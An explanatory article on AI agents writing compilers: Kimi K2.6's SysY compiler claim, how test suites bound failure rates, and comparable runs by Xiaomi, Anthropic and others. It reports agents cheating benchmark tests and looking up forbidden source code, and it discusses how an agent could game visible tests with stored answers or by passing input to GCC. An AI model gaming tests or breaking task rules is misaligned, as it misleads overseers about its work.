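A functional test consists of a SysY program, its correct output and sometimes an input file. The test script runs the compiler on the program to get assembly code. Another tool turns that into machine code and links it with the runtime library to make an executable. The script runs the executable with any input, either on the target processor or in an emulator, and compares what it prints with the correct output.

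The script also checks the exit code, the number that a program passes to the operating system when it ends. In SysY this is the value that `main` returns, so the example above should print nothing and end with exit code 9. Linux keeps only the lowest eight bits, which turns 300 into 44, so a test has to print results above 255 to check them in full.

A functional test checks the compiler only by running the program it produces. The compiler passes if that program gives the right answer within the time limit, even if the assembly code is clumsy. The version of the example with seven memory accesses per loop would pass, and so would the optimized one. The tests would also miss the mistake with −7 / 2 unless one of them divided a negative number.

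Some failures have causes other than translation. *修复了ir-opt的bug* (ptabmhn4l, 2026) records that in May 2026 a student compiler failed every performance test that used the functions for starting and stopping the timer. Those function names existed only as C macros, abbreviations that a C compiler expands before translating the program. The SysY compiler didn't expand them, so the linker searched the library for functions with those names and found none. After the fix, the compiler passed all 737 of the project's tests.

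Performance tests also require the correct answer, but they measure how long the compiled program takes to run. The clock functions let a test exclude work such as reading a large input file from the timing. Speed has no natural pass mark, so the 2020 competition compared the results with GCC's. A compiler can therefore pass every functional test and still do badly in the competition.

Many evaluations hide their tests from the compiler's developer so that the developer can't fix only the cases being tested. According to Xiaomi, the Peking University project has 233 hidden tests, of which 110 check the Koopa IR, 103 check the RISC-V code and 20 measure performance. A compiler can therefore pass nearly half the tests before it generates any machine code.

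SysY has no standard number of tests. The 2020 charter of China's national computer systems competition for university students (全国大学生计算机系统能力大赛) doesn't set a number and leaves the evaluation rules to a separate technical document. A perfect score on 140 tests, like the one Moonshot reported for K2.6, could mean different things depending on the test set, the version of SysY and whether the tests were hidden.

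## The ten-hour compiler run and what 140 passed tests show

The public evidence for the compiler run is a few lines in news articles. *Kimi K2.6 runs agents for days* reports that Moonshot, in a technical document it gave to VentureBeat, cited the 10 hours and the 140 tests and compared the job to two months of work by a team of four engineers. ZDNET also reported both figures, according to the news site Claw Times.

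Two outlets reported the same numbers, but both appear to be repeating Moonshot, so their agreement adds little evidence. VentureBeat wrote that the company "claims" the result, and didn't report trying the compiler. Moonshot doesn't appear to have published the document, the compiler's source code, a log of the run or the test results. Without the code, nobody outside the company can check the compiler. Moonshot disclosed more about its other demonstrations. For the trading engine, it gave throughput figures from before and after the run, and anyone can download the original engine and measure it.

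### What Moonshot left out

The reported facts would fit very different compilers, made in very different ways.

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of SysY | The 2020 version has no floating-point numbers |
| Language K2.6 wrote the compiler in | Some languages have more tools for building compilers, and more public SysY compilers to learn from |
| Target processor | A compiler that stops at intermediate code skips register allocation and assembly |
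| Test suite | Test suites differ in difficulty and coverage |
| Access to the tests | An agent that can see the tests can keep changing the code until they pass |
| Internet access and installed software | The agent could download an existing compiler or use one already on the machine |
| Opening instructions | A detailed plan leaves fewer design decisions to the model |
| Number of attempts | One success in one attempt is better evidence than one in twenty |
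| Number of agents and tokens | Both affect the cost and the amount of work behind the 10 hours |

"From scratch" can mean different things, as university compiler courses show. Students at Nankai University write a SysY compiler using the parser generators Bison and Yacc, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The framework code for a 2025 course at Tsinghua University, published by yikechayedan (2025) in *thss-2025-compiler-final*, is already set up for ANTLR, another parser generator. At Peking University, Ding had to start "from the very scratch", although the course staff supplied a virtual machine for running the intermediate code. K2.6 could have used any of these aids and still have worked "from scratch" by someone's standard.

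The agent could also have taken larger shortcuts. It could have translated SysY into the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and let LLVM allocate registers and write the assembly. It could even have avoided writing a compiler, because SysY is so close to C that a short script could pass each test program to GCC and get the right output nearly every time. There is no sign that K2.6 did this, and such a script would hardly have taken 10 hours to write. But the test score can't rule it out, so someone would have to check the source code, which would take a few minutes.

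It is also unclear whether one agent wrote the compiler or many. VentureBeat credits the work to K2.6 and discusses Agent Swarm separately, and Claw Times lists the compiler with the long coding sessions rather than with the swarm. Readers could easily connect the compiler to the swarm, because Yang told ZDNET that running 100 or even 1,000 sub-agents in parallel lets Moonshot finish complex tasks "within a timeframe that is tolerable for the real world". A ten-hour run with 300 sub-agents could be up to 3,000 agent-hours of work, compared with ten for a single agent.

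The number of attempts matters because a company can try a task many times and announce the best result. If K2.6 had only a one-in-five chance of producing a perfect compiler, ten attempts would give at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the announcement would look the same as if the model succeeded every time. K2.6's results do vary between attempts. It solved 54 of 151 coding tasks at least once in three attempts but only 32 in all three, according to *Kimi K2.6(Kimi for Coding)* (2026).

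### Which 140 tests

VentureBeat doesn't identify the test suite. It probably isn't the full set from the Peking University project, which has 233 tests, and none of that set's three groups has 140. The tests may instead come from the national compiler competition, which separates functional tests from performance tests. Moonshot also used the word "functional", but any developer might use it to describe correctness tests. Even if one year's competition set had exactly 140 tests, that would be good but only circumstantial evidence.

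The origin of the tests matters because many SysY tests are public. Ding's project page links to some of the Peking University test programs, and at least one public SysY compiler comes with a script for running a folder of functional tests labeled 2021. If Moonshot used an older public set, even one originally hidden from contestants, an agent with internet access could have downloaded the programs and their correct outputs. They could also have been in K2.6's training data.

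### If the tests were hidden

The claim is strongest if Moonshot drew the 140 test programs at random from a large collection and the agent never saw them. A perfect score would then put an upper limit on how often the compiler fails.

Let *p* be the share of programs in the collection that the compiler gets wrong. It handles one randomly chosen program correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and 140 in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰. To find the limit, we can ask how large *p* would have to be for that probability to fall to 5%:

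(1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 0.021

A compiler that fails on more than about 2.1% of programs like those in the tests would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 140. With a perfect score, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 2.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation, here 3/140, or 2.14%.

That is an upper limit, so the real rate could be zero. It could also be high enough to cause trouble:

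| Real failure rate | Chance of passing all 140 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 2.1% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.08% |

A compiler that gets one program in 100 wrong would pass all 140 tests about a quarter of the time. That failure rate is fine for a student project but bad for people who depend on the compiler, because they usually assume that a wrong answer comes from a mistake in their own code. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 consecutive passed tests.

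The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which tests in a suite usually aren't. Authors write one program to check nested loops, another to check array initializers, and so on. This can make a perfect score more impressive, because the authors target features that compilers often get wrong, but also less informative, because several tests may check nearly the same thing. If the 140 programs amounted to only 40 independent checks, the limit would rise from 2.1% to 7.2%.

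The limit also does not apply to programs of a different kind. Suppose the tests are about 50 lines long and the compiler gets 0.5% of programs like them wrong. A 1,000-line program is 20 times as long, so if each stretch of 50 lines carries the same independent risk, the compiler will get about 9.5% of the longer programs wrong (1 − 0.995²⁰).

### If the agent could see the tests

None of this arithmetic works if the agent could run the tests while it was writing the compiler. The formula assumes the tests are a random sample of the compiler's behavior, but the agent would have changed the compiler to pass those tests. Suppose the first complete version fails 14 of the 140. The agent reads the error messages, changes the code and reruns the tests until all 140 pass.

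How well such a compiler handles other programs depends on how the agent fixed the failures. Suppose one test calls a function with ten arguments and the compiled program crashes. A good fix calculates the stack position of every argument from the ninth on, while a poor fix adds the correct positions for only the ninth and tenth. Both make the test pass, but the poor fix fails on a function with eleven arguments. In the extreme case, a program could pass all 140 tests without compiling anything, by recognizing each test and outputting a stored answer.

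A compiler course at McGill University gives an idea of how large the gap can be. The course, which uses a different language from SysY, marks some of its tests as hidden. McGill University's *Test report* (2026) lists the results for one student's compiler:

| Part of the compiler | Other tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical analysis and parsing | 87 of 88 (99%) | 22 of 23 (96%) |
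| Syntax tree and semantic analysis | 110 of 112 (98%) | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Code generation | 32 of 33 (97%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The compiler did almost as well on the hidden tests as on the others in the first two parts, but much worse in code generation. If it had handled both kinds of code generation tests equally well, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The comparison covers a single compiler, and the instructors may have made the hidden tests harder. Still, one would expect the gap to appear in code generation, because a moderate set of tests can cover most of a grammar's limited number of rules, while code generation depends on how many variables, arguments and nested calls a program combines.

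It would be acceptable for K2.6 to use the tests while it worked. Human developers do this routinely, and an agent that works for 10 hours without a person needs some way to find its mistakes. Moonshot could have kept separate tests for the final evaluation, for example by letting the agent see 100 programs and holding back 40. Holding back more would be better, because passing all 40 would only put the failure rate below 7.2%, while passing 233 hidden tests would put it below 1.3%.

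Even when the test files are hidden, an agent that can submit its compiler as often as it likes and see the score each time can learn which changes help. With enough submissions, it could fit its compiler to the hidden tests. A strict evaluation would therefore allow only one final submission, or very few.

### Miscompilations and random programs

Miscompilations are the errors a test suite is most likely to miss. For instance, the faulty shortcut for dividing by 2 gives a wrong answer only for negative odd numbers, so a hand-written suite might never expose it.

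Compiler developers look for such errors with random program generators. A generator writes thousands of legal but meaningless programs, with combinations that people are unlikely to think of. One program might put 40 values into a single expression, which forces the compiler to move some of them out of registers and back. Nobody has worked out the correct output in advance, so the developers compile each program with two compilers and compare the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is probably wrong. Another tool then deletes as much of the program as it can while keeping the difference, which often leaves a few lines that show the error.

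The method suits SysY because GCC can serve as the second compiler. A SysY generator also has less to cover than one for C. For example, *SysY 语言定义(2022 版)* provides automatic conversions between `int` and `float` but no explicit casts. The generator must still avoid programs with no defined result, such as those that divide by zero or read past the end of an array, because two correct compilers can disagree on them.

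In 2011, University of Utah researchers reported that Csmith, their random generator of C programs, had exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers, including GCC and LLVM. Developers had already tested both for years with far more than 140 programs. A compiler that an agent wrote overnight very likely contains undetected bugs too, though SysY is a small language with fewer places for them to occur.

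Testing K2.6's compiler on 10,000 randomly generated programs would take less than an hour and a half on one processor core, at half a second per program. If 1% of such programs triggered the division mistake, a set of 140 would have a 24% chance of missing it, while a set of 10,000 would almost certainly catch it. If the compiler got all 10,000 right, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall from 2.1% to 0.03%, though only for the kind of program the generator produces. VentureBeat doesn't mention a random test.

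### The speed of the compiled programs

VentureBeat also gives no figures for how fast the compiled programs run, and a perfect score on functional tests doesn't show it. Some courses test for this separately. McGill University has 88 tests for register allocation, and one of the error codes in its report is for compiled programs that access memory too often. The compiler that passed 32 of the 33 ordinary code generation tests passed none of those 88. (The student may not have started that part yet.)

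A compiler is much harder to write if the programs it produces have to run fast. A simple compiler can translate one operation at a time without looking at the rest of the program, but an optimizing compiler has to analyze whole functions. In the 2020 competition, only 12 of the 21 compilers that passed every functional test produced code that clearly beat unoptimized GCC's. K2.6's compiler could belong to either group. Moonshot gave before-and-after speeds for its Zig and trading-engine runs but none for the compiler, which may mean that speed wasn't part of the task.

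### Public SysY compilers and the training data

K2.6 may have learned from finished SysY compilers during training. Students have published many, including Ding's from 2021 and the Nankai project that Ecosyste.ms lists. Moonshot hasn't disclosed K2.6's training data, but given how much repository code went into K2.5, it would be surprising if K2.6 had seen no SysY compilers.

This could have helped in three ways. The model might have reproduced long passages of an existing compiler. It might have remembered the usual design, such as which stages to write and how to lay out the stack, and written the code itself. Or it might have remembered typical mistakes, since a public project's history often records what its author had to fix. A human compiler writer who has read a textbook and two or three other compilers has the second and third advantages too, and few people would object to that.

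Moonshot itself treats success on unfamiliar material as stronger evidence. It described the inference run as "exceptional out-of-distribution generalization", meaning success on material unlike the training data, because few people use Zig. A SysY compiler is close to the opposite, since the specification, tests, tutorials and dozens of possible solutions may all be online.

Anyone with the source code could check for copying by comparing it with public compilers, as universities do with student assignments. A stronger test would be to change the language. An examiner could make subtraction group from right to left, so that `10 - 4 - 3` gives 9 instead of 3, or add a new kind of loop that affects every stage of the compiler. No public compiler would fit the altered rules. If K2.6 also needed about 10 hours for that version, it probably wasn't relying mainly on memorized code.

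Even so, building a working compiler takes much more than remembering how compilers work. The parser, type checker and code generator have to represent a program consistently, and one wrong assumption about the stack can make dozens of tests fail at once. Students find it hard even with textbooks, tutorials and often older compilers to consult. The Nankai project's description calls the course "widely regarded as the most difficult compulsory course in computer science".

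Rough arithmetic supports this. SysYc, the competition compiler written in Rust, has about 15,000 lines. At 12 tokens per line, that is 180,000 tokens, which a model could generate in an hour at 50 tokens per second. If K2.6's compiler was no longer than that, most of the 10 hours went to other things, such as reasoning, running tests and rewriting failed code. At the same speed, K2.6 could have generated up to 1.8 million tokens over the whole run, enough to fill its context window almost seven times. It would have had to keep a large program consistent while repeatedly losing its record of how it had written the code. A model can't do that just by recalling training data, although good tests make it much easier.

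### Four engineers and two months

Four engineers working for two months put in about 1,400 hours, compared with 10 for K2.6. VentureBeat doesn't explain how Moonshot arrived at the comparison, but Moonshot may have taken its numbers from the 2020 competition, whose limits were four students and just over nine weeks.

If so, the comparison has several weaknesses. Four was the largest team allowed, and nine weeks was the time available, so neither number measures how much anyone worked. The contestants were undergraduates, not professional engineers. They could start before registration closed, and some probably did. They were also competing on speed, so they would have spent a good part of their time on optimizations that functional tests don't measure.

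Other evidence suggests that the work takes less time. Ding alone wrote a compiler from SysY to RISC-V assembly for a one-semester course. Xiaomi estimates that the Peking University project takes one student several weeks. If that means six weeks of full-time work, the total is 240 hours, about a sixth of Moonshot's figure. Most students take other courses at the same time, so the real number is probably lower. An engineer who had written a compiler before would presumably be faster still.

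Four engineers for two months is probably several times too high an estimate for a compiler that is correct but slow, though it may be about right for one that could compete with GCC at `-O2`, as the best student teams' compilers did in 2020. Doing even 240 hours of work in 10 would save a lot of time, but this comparison leaves out the time somebody would need to read and check thousands of lines of unfamiliar code before relying on them.

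## Compilers built by other AI models

Several companies and researchers had AI models write compilers in 2026, and most disclosed more about their runs than Moonshot did. The compilers range from a student project in the same language as Kimi's to one that can build the Linux kernel.

### Xiaomi's SysY compiler

Xiaomi's run is the closest match to Kimi's. Its model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, came out in the same month as Kimi K2.6 and is similar in size, with 1.02 trillion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Xiaomi had the model write the Peking University course project in Rust. It finished in 4.3 hours with 672 tool calls, and its compiler passed all 233 of the course's hidden tests.

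The agent first wrote a rough version of the whole compiler, from lexical analysis to RISC-V assembly. That version passed 137 tests, or 59%, the first time it compiled. Only 110 tests check the Koopa IR, so at least 27 of the passes came from the RISC-V and performance groups, which means the rough version could already turn some programs into working machine code. The agent then completed the IR tests, the RISC-V tests and the performance tests, in that order.

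Xiaomi mentions one setback. When the agent reorganized its code at turn 512, two RISC-V tests that had passed began to fail. The agent found the causes and fixed them.

Zhang told a conference audience that the compiler passed all tests "on first submission", which seems to contradict the 59%. Both could be true if the agent submitted only once, at the end, and Xiaomi scored the earlier versions separately. But the agent knew at turn 512 that something had broken, and it may have learned this from its own tests or from the hidden tests' scores. If it saw the hidden tests' scores, the perfect score would be weaker evidence of how well the compiler handles other programs. Xiaomi's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts.

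### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with C, a much larger language than SysY. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, or 1.2 million tokens at 12 tokens per line. The agents generated 140 million tokens, over 100 times as many.

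Each agent worked in its own container, and a loop started a new session whenever the previous one ended. The agents had no coordinator. An agent claimed a job, such as parsing `if` statements, by adding a text file to the shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same job, Git forced the second to choose another. Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini instructed the agents to keep progress files up to date.

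Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The test program printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window, and wrote the details to a log file. It put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so an agent could find every failure with one search. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

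The agents could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing. The kernel was harder because it is one program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files from Claude's compiler, and the agent could narrow it down by moving some of them back to GCC. This let different agents look for different bugs.

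The compiler eventually built Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

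An x86 PC starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Claude's compiler still needs GCC for the Linux code that runs in it. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, but Claude's compiler produced more than 60. ARM and RISC-V versions of Linux don't have this part. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker because the agents' own versions were still unreliable. Carlini tried hard to remove these limitations, but fixes frequently broke something else.

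### What outsiders found in Claude's compiler

Anthropic published the source code, and other people began testing it within hours. On a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, the compiler couldn't compile the "hello world" example in its own instructions, because it didn't look in the right folders for two standard files.

*CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) ran a larger test of Claude's compiler, on the Linux kernel and the database program SQLite. The compiler handled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking then failed with about 40,000 missing references. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini. This test used GCC only for the 16-bit code and for files already written in assembly, so the errors may have come from the unreliable assembler that Carlini had avoided.

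SQLite built with Claude's compiler gave correct answers, but it took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a set of database operations that took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was built with GCC without optimization, or 737 times as long. Turning on optimization in Claude's compiler made no difference because the compiler ignores that setting.

The figure of 737 is misleading, though, because a single query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total, compared with 0.047 seconds under GCC. Without that query, Claude's version was roughly ten times slower. harshanu.space attributes the slow query to the compiler's habit of keeping variables in memory instead of registers, which makes each pass through SQLite's main loop about four times slower, and says that this compounds over a billion passes. But making every pass four times slower makes the whole loop only four times slower, however many passes there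 are. No ordinary processor could make a billion passes in 0.047 seconds, so the GCC version must have reached the answer in fewer passes. Perhaps the compiler mistranslated the part of SQLite that chooses how to run a query, which would change the query's speed but not its answer.

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a satire with real measurements. Switching from GCC to Claude's compiler reduced speed by more than 70% on average across eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of performance tests. One of the eight programs crashed every time on an ARM processor.

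The best evidence on correctness comes from the random program generators described earlier. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, started from a report that the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, two generators written by Regehr's research group. Regehr ran YARPGen, reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix. After 11 fixes, Regehr found no further miscompilations in about 200,000 programs from each generator. With 95% confidence, the remaining failure rate is therefore below about 0.0015% for each kind of program.

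Regehr considers the 11 bugs basic, the kind a programmer introduces by not reading the C standard closely. For instance, C defines `-8u` as a large positive number, 4,294,967,288 with 32-bit integers, but the compiler could treat it as −8. Ten of the 11 involve unsigned integers or integers of different sizes. SysY has only one integer type, so a SysY compiler can't have those bugs. A C compiler is harder to build partly because C has many more rules of this sort.

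Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, read the source code and was more pessimistic than Regehr's later results justified. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) describes a competent textbook design with nothing new in it, much of it effectively a translation of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Some design choices seemed aimed at passing tests, and Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite. Regehr had also thought the compiler might be too specialized to repair, but 11 fixes were enough, which suggests the basic design was sound, at least for the part of C that the two generators cover. Neither reviewer considers the compiler close to usable for real products.

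### A C compiler for $44

By August 2026, Huang, Liang and colleagues had also used AI agents to produce a C compiler, which they described in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026). The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, in a system called EvoX Genesis. The run lasted 123.4 hours and used $44.38 worth of tokens, about 1/450 of what Anthropic spent on Carlini's compiler.

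Genesis avoids very long conversations by having each agent work on one folder for a limited session, then discarding the agent's conversation. The next agent starts from the latest accepted version of the project and from notes stored in its folders. The run used 1,019 such sessions. An agent can pass part of its job to a child agent, but must review and test the child's changes before they enter the project. People wrote the specification, chose the outside tests and started each of the two main phases.

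The compiler passed all 220 programs in one public test suite and 32 of 36 programs from LLVM's, and it could compile SQLite. Huang and colleagues also tested it on 100 random programs generated by Csmith. At first it handled 61 correctly, failed to compile 29 and mistranslated six, while four ran too long to check. After repairs it handled 93 correctly. The other seven ran too long, both with this compiler and with Clang, an established one. The later checks used the same 100 programs that had exposed the errors, so new random programs, like Regehr's, would be a better test.

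Compiling Linux accounted for much of Carlini's difficulty, and Huang and colleagues don't report doing it, which also limits the comparison with Anthropic's $20,000. The Genesis compiler has 219,676 lines of Rust, more than twice as many as Claude's, but the extra length isn't an advantage. In a Hacker News discussion of Carlini's experiment, one programmer pointed out that TCC, a human-written C compiler that people have used to build a bootable Linux, had only about 15,000 lines.

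### A compiler that compiles itself

The best-documented case comes from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, one Claude Sonnet 5 agent wrote a small operating system and then the assembler, C compiler and linker to build it. The three tools took 6.2 hours of activity over four days, while the operating system had taken 35 minutes. Together with their small C library, the tools have 6,430 lines. They handle a reduced form of C, with no numbers wider than 32 bits.

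The agent tested its tools by having them compile themselves. It used GCC once, to compile their source code into a first version. That version compiled the same source into a second, and the second compiled it into a third. The second and third were byte-for-byte identical, so the tools no longer depended on GCC's way of translating code. The test doesn't prove that they translate everything correctly, because a compiler can reproduce itself and still mishandle a feature that its own source never uses. The agent therefore also started the operating system after changes and checked what it printed.

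Monperrus published the complete transcript, which records 113 defects in the system, 57 of them in the C compiler. Only 59 of the 113 appear in the project's saved history, so most readers of the finished code would never learn of the other 54. In 45 cases the faulty part gave no error message. One such bug made the compiler read the code for a backspace as the letter *b*, so the operating system deleted a character whenever someone typed a *b*.

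Another bug survived because of a weak test. The compiler miscalculated the positions of array elements, but the test program wrote and read the array at the same wrong positions, so it got the right values. The error appeared only when a program read an array that Linux had written. Of the 12 defects in the agent's own testing tools, the worst caused a tool to report success after a step had failed.

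Formal proofs don't remove the need for such tests. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) comes with a list of the defects that testing found in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The Stockholm agent stopped after each phase of work on the tools and waited for the user to tell it to continue. Half of the 28 prompts were nudges such as "proceed" or "go" that added no information. A harness that sent "proceed" automatically could have replaced most of them, and Moonshot may have used something similar for its runs. Monperrus also cautions that one session shows that the result is possible, not how often it happens.

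### Kimi K3's compiler for GPU programs

Moonshot returned to compilers in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which wrote MiniTriton, a small compiler modeled on Triton. Programmers use Triton to write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). They describe an operation on whole blocks of numbers, and Triton's compiler divides it among the thousands of small calculations that a GPU does at once.

MiniTriton has its own intermediate representation for these blocks. The compiler builds on MLIR, an existing toolkit for compiler writers, and produces PTX, a low-level language that NVIDIA's software translates into machine instructions. Moonshot describes MiniTriton as built "from scratch", but MLIR and NVIDIA's software, both written by humans, handle some of the work.

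According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, the compiled programs were at least as fast as those from Triton and `torch.compile`, another widely used tool. Moonshot shows the results on a roofline chart, which compares a program's speed with the most the hardware could achieve, given the limits of the processor's arithmetic and memory speeds. Adding two long lists of numbers, for example, takes little arithmetic, so any reasonable compiler will come close to the memory limit. Matching Triton is more impressive on programs such as matrix multiplication, where the compiler has to keep the arithmetic units busy.

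The claim covers only "supported" benchmarks, so it leaves out any that MiniTriton couldn't run. Moonshot also used MiniTriton to train nanoGPT, a small language model, and the training error followed the reference run closely but not exactly. This shows that the compiler's parts work together on a realistic job. But training can tolerate small numerical errors, so it is a less strict test than comparing exact outputs. Moonshot's post doesn't give the length of the coding run or the number of tool calls or attempts.

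### The compilers compared

| Compiler and model | Time | Effort | Result | Known faults or gaps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysY, Kimi K2.6 | 10 hours | not given | 140 of 140 functional tests | test suite not named; no public source code | VentureBeat |
| SysY, MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 4.3 hours | 672 tool calls | 233 of 233 hidden tests | unclear what feedback the agent had | Xiaomi |
| C, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | two weeks | nearly 2,000 sessions; just under $20,000 | builds Linux; 99% on most test suites | needs GCC for 16-bit code; slow output; miscompilations | Carlini |
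| C, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 123.4 hours | 1,019 sessions; $44.38 | 220 of 220 and 32 of 36 on two suites | random tests reused the same 100 programs | Huang and colleagues |
| Reduced C, Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.2 hours | one session with 28 prompts, including other work | compiles itself and a small operating system | a person had to restart the agent | Monperrus |
| GPU programs, Kimi K3 | not given | not given | as fast as Triton or faster on supported benchmarks | unsupported benchmarks not reported | Kimi |

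Claude Opus 4.6's compiler has the longest list of faults largely because outsiders could examine it. Nobody has published a comparable examination of the SysY compilers, so we can't infer much about their quality from their short lists of faults.

Readers can't use the table to rank the models either. A full C compiler that builds Linux is a much bigger job than a SysY compiler, and 16 agents working for two weeks did far more than one agent working overnight. Kimi's and Xiaomi's compilers are both for SysY, but their test suites probably differ.

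### Benchmarks for building whole programs

Unlike these cases, benchmarks can show how often an agent finishes such a project, because they test many agents on the same tasks and count the failures too.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 long tasks, with five attempts at each. K2.6 was in two of the combinations. One task is to build a C compiler in Rust, with 896 tests that compare its results with GCC's. Another is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in a different language. The tasks have time limits of two to ten hours and would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

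Desai and colleagues analyzed 526 failures, of which 42% came from code that didn't work and 31% from running out of time. In all but two cases, better testing by the agent might have exposed the problem before submission. Agents also submitted an attempt to cheat the tests in about 10% of runs, and the benchmark's defenses caught every attempt the researchers identified. These defenses have to block shortcuts such as a compiler that secretly passes its input to GCC.

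*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents even less to start from. An agent receives a finished program and its user documentation, but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original any number of times, but it can't see the tests or use the internet. The 200 programs include a C compiler, the PHP interpreter and SQLite.

None of the nine models initially tested fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task by May 12, six days after the paper's date. Neither paper tested Claude Fable 5 or GPT 5.6 Sol, which Moonshot ranked above K3 in July, so the scores no longer reliably show how well the best models perform.

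Agents may have scored low on ProgramBench partly because they stopped too soon. They could take up to 1,000 steps, but Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls to the model and GPT 5.4 averaged only 16, too few to show how well it would do in ten hours. By contrast, Carlini's loop never let the agents stop, and Xiaomi's agent made 672 tool calls building a compiler for a small language.

When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, they flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code, which the instructions forbade. An agent building a SysY compiler would have at least as strong an incentive to look up existing code, since many solutions are public.

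### Why compilers suit agents, and what may not carry over

A compiler has an unusually exact specification. The SysY definition determines the result of `-7 / 2`, for example, so an agent doesn't have to ask anyone. The agent can also check its work automatically. For C or SysY, GCC can supply the right answer for almost any program the agent writes. The stages have clear boundaries, so an agent can finish the intermediate code before working on registers, as Xiaomi's did. Lattner adds that compilers are easy to learn from existing code because they have consistent names and well-documented designs.

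Most software projects have less complete specifications and tests than a compiler does. If a company asks for a less confusing billing page, a test can confirm that the page loads and that the sums are right, but not that customers understand it, so an agent could work for ten hours and pass every test without solving the problem. In the Hacker News discussion, one programmer argued that no real project outside research starts with a complete specification and an extensive test suite. Another replied that working out the specification is often the hardest part.

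The same discussion included a possible example of how much tests matter. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler but struggled with the assembler, which some programmers consider easier. One commenter suspected that the model had no ready-made test suite for the assembler. Five months later, Sonnet 5 produced a working assembler using tests it wrote itself. Sonnet 5 was also a newer model working on a smaller set of instructions, so the tests may not fully explain its success.

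Much practical work resembles a compiler project. When a company moves an old program to a new language, it can check the new version against the old one's output, and Lattner expects AI to take over many such rewrites. They are probably the best candidates for runs like Kimi's. But SWE-Marathon includes several of them, and its low scores show that agents in mid-2026 couldn't succeed reliably even with a precise goal and automatic tests. A new kind of product would pose the same engineering problems, and somebody would first have to decide what counts as success. Carlini, who once tested companies' software for security holes, worries that people will see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

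## The two optimization runs: model inference in Zig and a trading engine in Java

The Zig and exchange-core runs had no natural end point, because a working program can nearly always be made a little faster. The compiler, by contrast, was done once it passed its tests. The size of a speedup also depends on the machine and on how slow the program was at the start, so we can conclude little from a large speedup until we know both.

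### What an inference program does for each token

K2.6 downloaded Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba language model, to a Mac and wrote a program in Zig to run it. The model has about 0.8 billion parameters, also called weights. Such a program first turns the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these numbers through the model's layers, where most of the work is multiplying them by the weights and adding up the results. After the last layer, it has a score for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

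The program can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it normally generates new ones one at a time, because each depends on the one before. For every new token it has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 0.8 billion weights needs about 1.6 billion multiplications and additions per token, and a recent Mac's graphics processor can do trillions per second.

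Willison (2026) describes a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters running on an iPhone. The phone's memory can't hold the model, so the program reads the weights it needs from storage for each token. It generates only 0.6 tokens per second.

Most language models keep a growing record of earlier tokens to avoid processing them again. Newer Qwen models do this in only some of their layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the Qwen3.5-0.8B model K2.6 used, 48 of the 64 layers instead carry forward a running state, according to jeanfbrito, a programmer who tested it on a Mac. If the smaller model has a similar mixture, K2.6 had to write and optimize two quite different kinds of layer.

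### From 15 to 193 tokens per second

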